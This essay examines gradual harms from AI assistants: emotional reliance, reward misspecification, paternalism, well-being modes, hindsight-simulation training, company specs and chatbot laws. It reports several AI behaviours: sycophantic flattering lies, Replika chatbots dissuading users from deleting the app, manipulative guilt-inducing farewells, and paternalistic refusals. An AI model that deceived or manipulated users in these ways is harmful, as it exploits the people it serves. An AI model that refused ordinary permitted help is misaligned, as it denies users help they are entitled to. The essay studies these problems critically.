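*Reward misspecification* means training a system on a reward that leaves out something its designers care about. Researchers have long known of this problem. Much gradual harm fits the description, because ratings leave out later effects, but discrete harmful acts can have the same origin. For example, rewarding approval can produce a single flattering lie as well as a year of unhelpful reassurance.

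This view seems right for dependence, lost skills and neglected friendships, which are a familiar kind of problem that takes longer to notice. But familiar tests may still miss them. Toxicologists test the effects of a single large dose of a chemical separately from those of small daily doses over months. Slow poisoning involves no new chemistry, but a laboratory that ran only single-dose tests would miss it. Similarly, OpenAI's launch tests before the April 2025 update did not cover emotional reliance. Treating gradual harm as a separate problem in testing would at least make someone responsible for looking for it.

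Preference change fits the description of reward misspecification less well. Calling a reward misspecified implies that there is a correct one, at least in principle, but in the case of Bob and the conspiracy theories there is no agreed correct reward. The designers could add a rule against illegitimate influence, but they would first need an account of which influences are legitimate, and measuring for longer wouldn't supply one.

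Of the gradual harms, preference change is therefore the strongest candidate for a new kind of problem, but there is also the least evidence that ordinary assistants cause it.

### Harm to a society

In 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues used the term *gradual disempowerment* for a slow loss of human influence over society as a whole. Economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes, attention and consent. As AI systems take over more of what people contribute, institutions need people less and have less reason to respond to what people want. No AI system has to seize power for this to happen, and each step may look like an ordinary gain in efficiency.

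Two of Kulveit's co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on the study of Claude conversations, but that study is about situational disempowerment, which happens to one person at a time. Its rates don't measure how much influence people are losing over their governments or employers.

Either kind of harm can happen without the other. Ruth could lose touch with her sister in a society that is otherwise doing well. A worker might hand most of her job to an AI system, enjoy the free time and still approve of the choice after careful thought. If nearly everyone does the same, a government that no longer depends on taxes from wages may pay less attention to all of them. She would then be worse off because of what millions of other people did with their assistants, even though her own served her well.

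Denton and colleagues describe a similar problem with shared knowledge. People who work something out for themselves often leave behind an explanation that others can use. If everyone gets a private answer from an AI instead, each person may learn as much as she needs while shared knowledge stops growing. They present this as speculation by other researchers, and also cite growing evidence that AI help makes people's ideas more alike. No user would notice that loss in her own work.

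An assistant that served every user's considered interests perfectly could still contribute to harms like these, so the four premises don't cover them. Following individual users for longer wouldn't reveal them either. Researchers would have to track wages, elections and public knowledge, and they can't randomly assign half of a society to live without AI. The two kinds of harm may be connected, since people who have stopped forming their own views would probably be slower to resist a loss of political influence. But even skilled, sociable and independent-minded citizens could lose their influence if their employers and government no longer needed them.

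## Serving long-term interests without paternalism

A developer who accepts that nightly reassurance is harming Ruth still has to decide what the assistant should do when she opens the app on the ninetieth evening. She is an adult with a lawful question about her own life, and she hasn't asked anyone to look after her.

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may compel a person only to prevent harm to others, and that "his own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant". He did think it was a good reason to argue or plead with him. In one of Mill's examples, a man is about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is merely risky, the bystander should warn him and let him decide.

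On the philosopher Gerald Dworkin's definition, one party treats another paternalistically if three conditions hold:

1. It interferes with her liberty or autonomy.
2. It does so without her consent.
3. It does so only because it believes this will serve her own good.

An assistant that won't tell Ruth how to secretly read her partner's phone is not being paternalistic towards her, because it refuses for her partner's sake.

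### A company that decides what people really want

Isaiah Berlin warned in 1958 that anyone who claims to know what people "really" want can ignore what they actually say and bully them on behalf of their real selves. A company that trains an assistant to judge its users' real interests makes that claim about all of them at once. If the assistant has a wrong theory of relationships, it could misadvise millions of people on the same day, whereas a relative with the same theory would misadvise one family. Because the company also needs revenue, it might conclude that paying for a subscription is in its users' real interests.

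OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* raises a related concern about the good of society. If OpenAI trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of that good, it would be making moral judgments at a very broad level. The concern seems at least as strong when the question is a person's own good, where Mill thought outsiders were especially likely to interfere wrongly.

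Mistakes would be common even with a fairly accurate detector. Suppose 100 of 10,000 users have a harmful habit, and a detector catches 90 of them but also flags 5% of everyone else. It then flags 585 people, 495 of whom don't have the habit. If the assistant refuses to talk to the people flagged, most of them lose a harmless comfort, whereas asking them a question instead takes only a few seconds of their time.

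Developers could correctly reply that training on approval already influences users, so no neutral option exists. This means a company should have to defend its present choice as well as any new one, but it doesn't show that the company deserves more discretion.

### Four ways to respond to Ruth

The assistant could respond in several ways, which interfere with her to very different degrees:

| Response | What happens on the ninetieth evening | Is it paternalistic? |
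|---|---|---|
| Refusing | The assistant won't discuss the messages again | Yes, if it refuses only for her good |
| Giving unasked advice | It answers, then asks whether she has raised this with her partner | Barely, since she can ignore the question |
| Changing a default | It starts encouraging every user to talk to other people, unless they switch this off | Somewhat, depending on whether she knows and how easily she can switch it off |
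| Offering a choice of modes | It asks whether she wants reassurance or help preparing to talk to him | No, provided she makes a real choice |

A chatbot's refusal restricts Ruth less than a government ban on the conversation would, because she can open another chatbot. Similarly, a friend who declines to discuss the same texts for the ninetieth time hasn't taken away her freedom. But she may well move to a more agreeable chatbot, in which case the refusal has achieved nothing.

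Unasked advice is close to what Mill recommended for the man at the bridge, but it can become nagging if the assistant repeats it every night. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) notes that heavy-handed guidance can make people resist it. In their paper on socioaffective alignment, Kirk and colleagues suggest that an assistant could use evidence and sound argument to help people change their behaviour, if they want that help.

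Every product has defaults, so changing one only replaces a setting that Ruth didn't choose in the first place. The concern is that she may not find out about the change. For example, an assistant could make its reassurance slightly less comforting each week without telling her. She couldn't object to a change she hadn't noticed, and even if it did her good, it would meet all of Dworkin's conditions for paternalism.

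### An opt-in mode for well-being

Anderson and colleagues propose that companies offer at least one widely accessible mode that they train and evaluate for long-term well-being. Users would opt in to it, and companies could keep their standard assistant. Immediate preference would remain a reasonable target for work such as coding or summarising.

Users would also choose the AI's role. A *concierge* does what the user asks, a *collaborator* thinks the problem through with them, and a *coach* challenges them when it matters. If Ruth asks for help with a message to her partner, the concierge writes it. The collaborator asks what she wants him to understand, and the coach might ask why she is writing when he will be home on Friday.

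When the assistant disagrees with the user, it should briefly explain why, using her stated goals or the evidence, and she should be able to overrule it. Anderson and colleagues also want it to watch for patterns across conversations, such as repeated requests for reassurance or growing certainty based on weak evidence. It could then slow down, name the pattern and ask whether she would like a different mode, before suggesting anything stronger. Companies would disclose what each mode optimises for and repeat the tests after major updates.

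They defend the proposal against paternalism concerns by pointing to choice, reversibility and openness. They concede that defaults and labels can still steer people, and want those audited too. For example, labelling one mode "growth" and another "basic" would not present the choice neutrally.

The comparisons with a therapist or mentor suit the proposal better than the one with a parent who refuses a child sweets. People choose a therapist or mentor and can leave, so hearing unwelcome things is part of what they signed up for, whereas paternalism takes its name from a parent's relationship with a child.

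The proposal would require changes to training as well as a new button. Anderson and colleagues argue that instructions added to an assistant trained for approval would keep conflicting with what it had learned to do. But theirs is a position paper, and they haven't built the mode or tested whether it improves anyone's life.

### Whether the people most at risk would choose it

People who are becoming dependent on an agreeable assistant may be the least likely to ask for a less agreeable one. When Ibrahim and colleagues let people choose between unlabelled styles, a little over half wanted to continue with the sycophantic version. Ruth might have chosen a coach on the first evening, when she still expected to talk to her partner that week, but by the third month she may not see any need for one.

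Some people do bind themselves in advance, though. Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered smokers in the Philippines a savings account whose balance they would forfeit if they failed a urine test for nicotine six months later. Only 11% signed up. Even so, the whole group offered the account was about 3 percentage points more likely than a comparison group to pass the test, and the difference remained at a surprise test after a year. If the offer worked only through those who signed, it raised their chance of quitting by about 27 percentage points. So a voluntary restraint can greatly help the people who accept it but leave most of the problem unsolved when few do.

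How a company offers the mode could matter as much as what the mode does. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 users are at risk and that the mode protects half of those who use it. A company could put it in a menu where 10% of users find and choose it. It could instead offer it to people who show a worrying pattern, reaching 80% of those at risk and 10% of the others, with 30% accepting. Or it could make it the default, which 70% keep. These rates are invented:

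| How users get the mode | At-risk users in it | Other users in it | People protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a menu | 50 | 950 | 25 |
| By an offer after a pattern appears | 120 | 285 | 60 |
| By default | 350 | 6,650 | 175 |

The default protects the most people but also challenges thousands who don't need it and didn't ask for it. An offer made at the right time does better than a menu and still leaves the decision to the user. But if people at risk accepted the offer only a tenth of the time, it would protect just 20 of them, fewer than the menu.

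Even after signing up, Ruth will probably switch off the coach on a bad evening if she can do it with one tap. She could agree in advance that any such change takes effect the next morning. That would be a real restriction, but she would have chosen it, and she could end it by waiting a night.

### Rating an answer after seeing what happened

A mode trained for long-term well-being needs some measure of what happens later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried to supply one without waiting for real consequences. Their method, *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation*, shows the evaluator a simulated outcome before asking for a rating. They tested it mainly on a shopping assistant:

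1. A simulated shopper asks about three products. The assistant can see all their features and the shopper can't.
2. The shopper decides to buy one of them or nothing.
3. A language model acting as a *world model* works out what follows, such as whether the television has the resolution the shopper needed.
4. The simulated shopper learns this and then says which of two assistants gave better service.
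5. The researchers train the assistant on these comparisons by the usual methods.

Ordinary ratings depend on what the user expects to happen, and the assistant can influence her expectations. In simplified notation, the two kinds of rating estimate

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}\big[U(s)\big], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\big[U(s)\big]$$

$s$ is the state of the world after the conversation, and $U$ is how well things then go for the user. The first expression takes the average using her beliefs $b$, which the assistant helped to form. The second uses the world model's estimate $P$, which the researchers can keep separate from anything the assistant said.

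Liang and colleagues scored a purchase that failed the shopper's requirement at −1, no purchase at 0, and the cheapest suitable product at 1. Suppose no television in the shop has the feature a shopper needs, but the assistant falsely claims that the cheapest one does, and she is 90% sure the claim is true. She expects buying it to score $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-1) = 0.8$, so she rates the lie above an honest answer that leads her to buy nothing. In hindsight, the lie scores −1 and the honest answer 0, so she would rate the honest answer higher.

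The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop in ten scenarios with one of two versions of a small model, Llama‑3‑8B:

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value to the shopper (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
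| Regret rate, based on whether buyers returned the item | 64% | 23% |

Before people learned the outcome, they rated an assistant that had served them well almost the same as one that had misled them. The hindsight version gained its advantage without losing much immediate satisfaction, which should interest companies that worry about annoying their customers. But on a standard test of sycophancy, it scored only slightly better than the other version (0.667 against 0.700, where lower is better).

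Liang and colleagues show theoretically that simulated outcomes can remove the assistant's incentive to create false hopes even if the world model makes mistakes, because the assistant can't influence those mistakes. But the mistakes can still lead to bad advice. The decisive facts in the shop example were in a table, whereas a world model would have to infer whether Ruth's partner would welcome an honest conversation from what people have written about other couples. If it overestimates how well such conversations go, training will produce an assistant that pushes too many people into them. The company's model of relationships would then be shaping the advice, which brings back the worry about power.

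The guess is harder over long periods. If a simulation has a 99% chance of staying on track each day, it has about a 40% chance of still being on track after ninety days. Real errors may cancel out instead of accumulating, but Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query may not be enough for complex situations that develop over a long time.

A simulated evaluator also has to have some set of values. A simulated Ruth in the third month may be glad that she no longer needs to discuss her partner with anyone, as the converted Bob was glad of his conspiracy theories. Hindsight can show that an expectation about a television was false, but not whether Ruth's earlier or later values should be used to judge the outcome.

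Simulation therefore looks most useful where the outcome is soon clear and people agree on what counts as a good one. For slower effects, developers could at least compare the simulated outcomes with those of users who have agreed to answer questions weeks later. Anderson and colleagues suggest other signals, listed here from the fewest resources needed to the most. Developers could score single answers for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty. They could use a model that predicts how a conversation will turn out from its opening. Or they could collect real outcomes and compare whole conversations. Even the first method needs some data on real outcomes, to check that answers with those features benefit people.

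### What Anthropic and OpenAI say they want

Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training Claude, that "acceptable forms of reliance are those that a person would endorse on reflection". For example, a user may want working code without learning to write it, but the situation is different if she has said she wants to improve. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about her having other good sources of support.

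This is close to the standard of harm used for Ruth so far, and it has the same practical weakness, because Claude can't observe what she would endorse. Askell and colleagues leave that to Claude's judgement. They want Claude to attend to users' long-term flourishing, avoid fostering excessive reliance and treat people as adults who can determine what is good for them. They explain that they don't simply write a rule because a model trained always to recommend professional help, even when that isn't in the person's interest, might learn to care more about covering itself than about the person.

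OpenAI updated its Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the document as organised around five values, including human agency and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant social and professional norms. The update also adds guidance on using past conversations and stored memories to understand what people want. A model would need this history to recognise that a request was Ruth's ninetieth.

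*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI rejects both a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that privately decides what someone "really" wants. The model should consider how a user might respond to relevant facts or more time to think. For instance, it can point out that she might regret an angry email. It shouldn't treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has already made.

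The companies differ mostly in emphasis. Anthropic asks what reliance a person would endorse and gives Claude some room to infer the answer. OpenAI states more explicitly that the model has no authority to act on such an inference. Under either approach, the model would probably offer Ruth some comfort and then ask whether she has spoken to him.

Both documents describe intended behaviour. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may not always behave as they intend. *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report, cites Reuters for OpenAI's statement that its current models don't yet fully reflect the updated Spec. Mowshowitz criticises many of the Spec's new examples for having obvious answers, which gives a model little help with hard cases. An angry email is a fairly easy case, since most people have regretted sending one, but Ruth's question is harder because no single evening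 gives her anything to regret.

### How much emotional reliance the companies report

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's active users and 0.03% of messages in a given week showed signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was roughly 1.2 million people. Anthropic, in its summary of the Claude study by Sharma and colleagues, reports severe reliance or dependence in about one conversation in 2,500 and severe attachment in one in 1,200. The companies' figures aren't comparable, because OpenAI counted users and messages over a week and Anthropic counted single conversations.

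OpenAI also tested its models on difficult conversations about emotional reliance. An updated GPT‑5 behaved as the company wanted 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the previous GPT‑5. Clinicians who reviewed such conversations found 42% fewer undesirable answers from the new model than from GPT‑4o. The company said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests before future launches, which fills a gap that the sycophantic update had exposed.

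The answers improved substantially by OpenAI's own criteria, but this doesn't show whether users became less dependent, which would require following them over time. The 0.15% estimate also depends on users revealing their attachment in what they type. Ruth writes about her partner and never about the assistant, so she would probably not be among the 1.2 million.

### Reminders required by law

Two American states have introduced rules that depend on how long someone uses a chatbot. California's SB 243 took effect in January 2026 and applies to *companion chatbots*, which the law defines by their ability to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must by default give the user a reminder at least every three hours of continuing conversation. The reminder must tell the user to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human.

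New York's companion law took effect in November 2025 and covers adults too. Operators must tell users at the start of a conversation that they aren't talking to a human. This opening notice is required at most once a day, but operators must repeat it at least every three hours if the conversation continues. They don't have to suggest a break. Both laws also require a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts.

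If Ruth talks to her assistant for twenty minutes each evening, she spends thirty hours with it over ninety days but never reaches the three-hour mark. Nobody in the month-long ChatGPT trial averaged close to three hours a day. The timers therefore catch marathon sessions, which may be the most urgent cases, but miss a habit of short ones. To detect the habit, the company would have to count days of use or repeated requests and keep the records needed to do so.

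There is little direct evidence on whether such reminders reduce chatbot use or improve anyone's well-being. In a rough comparison from gambling, Michael Auer, Doris Malischnig and Mark Griffiths studied an online slot-machine site that began showing players a message after 1,000 games in a row. About nine times as many sessions ended at that point as before, but this was still only around 1% of the sessions that reached the message. A message so easy to add may be worth having even at that rate, but it wouldn't solve the problem.

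Reminding people that a chatbot isn't human could also be a mistake. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in 2026 that most users already know this, and that the reminder might distress someone who feels she has nobody else to confide in. If she does have a friend, suggesting that she call that particular person might help her more.

Reminders are mild by Dworkin's test, since an adult can dismiss one and carry on. The case for protecting people from their own choices is much stronger for children than for adults.

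### What it costs to recommend less use

A company that tells people to close the app may lose money, depending on how it charges. Suppose Ruth pays $20 a month and each evening's conversation costs ten cents to run. If she comes thirty evenings a month, the company keeps $17. If a coach mode persuades her to come only ten times, it keeps $19, as long as she goes on paying. But if the change makes her more than about 10.5% likely to cancel that month, the company can expect to lose money. If it charges for each conversation or sells advertising instead, it loses income every evening she stays away.

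Anderson and colleagues argue that usage-based pricing and retention targets reward continued interaction even when less would be better. Companies that make companion apps have a particularly strong motive to keep users. Kirk and colleagues quote Replika's chief executive asking "how can you not fall in love with that?" about something that is always there and never criticises you. They also report that Replika chatbots have directly dissuaded users from deleting the app.

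Julian De Freitas and colleagues studied how companion apps respond when people say goodbye. In more than a third of the farewells, the app replied with a manipulative message, for instance by making the user feel guilty for leaving. In experiments, such messages increased engagement after the goodbye by up to fourteen times. They also made people more inclined to stop using the app, so the tactic may hurt the business in the long run. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, too, the user eventually quits a product that holds her attention without benefiting her.

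Denton and colleagues note that some online platforms have asked users directly about their well-being or nudged them towards healthier use, but that optimising platforms for long-term well-being remains an unsolved problem. If only one company tried it with an assistant, it would also risk losing customers to a more flattering competitor before anyone could see the benefit. Rules that applied to all companies could reduce that risk. Requiring companies to disclose what each mode optimises for would interfere with users less than requiring every assistant to be a coach, and Ruth would learn whether the company counts her nightly return as a success.
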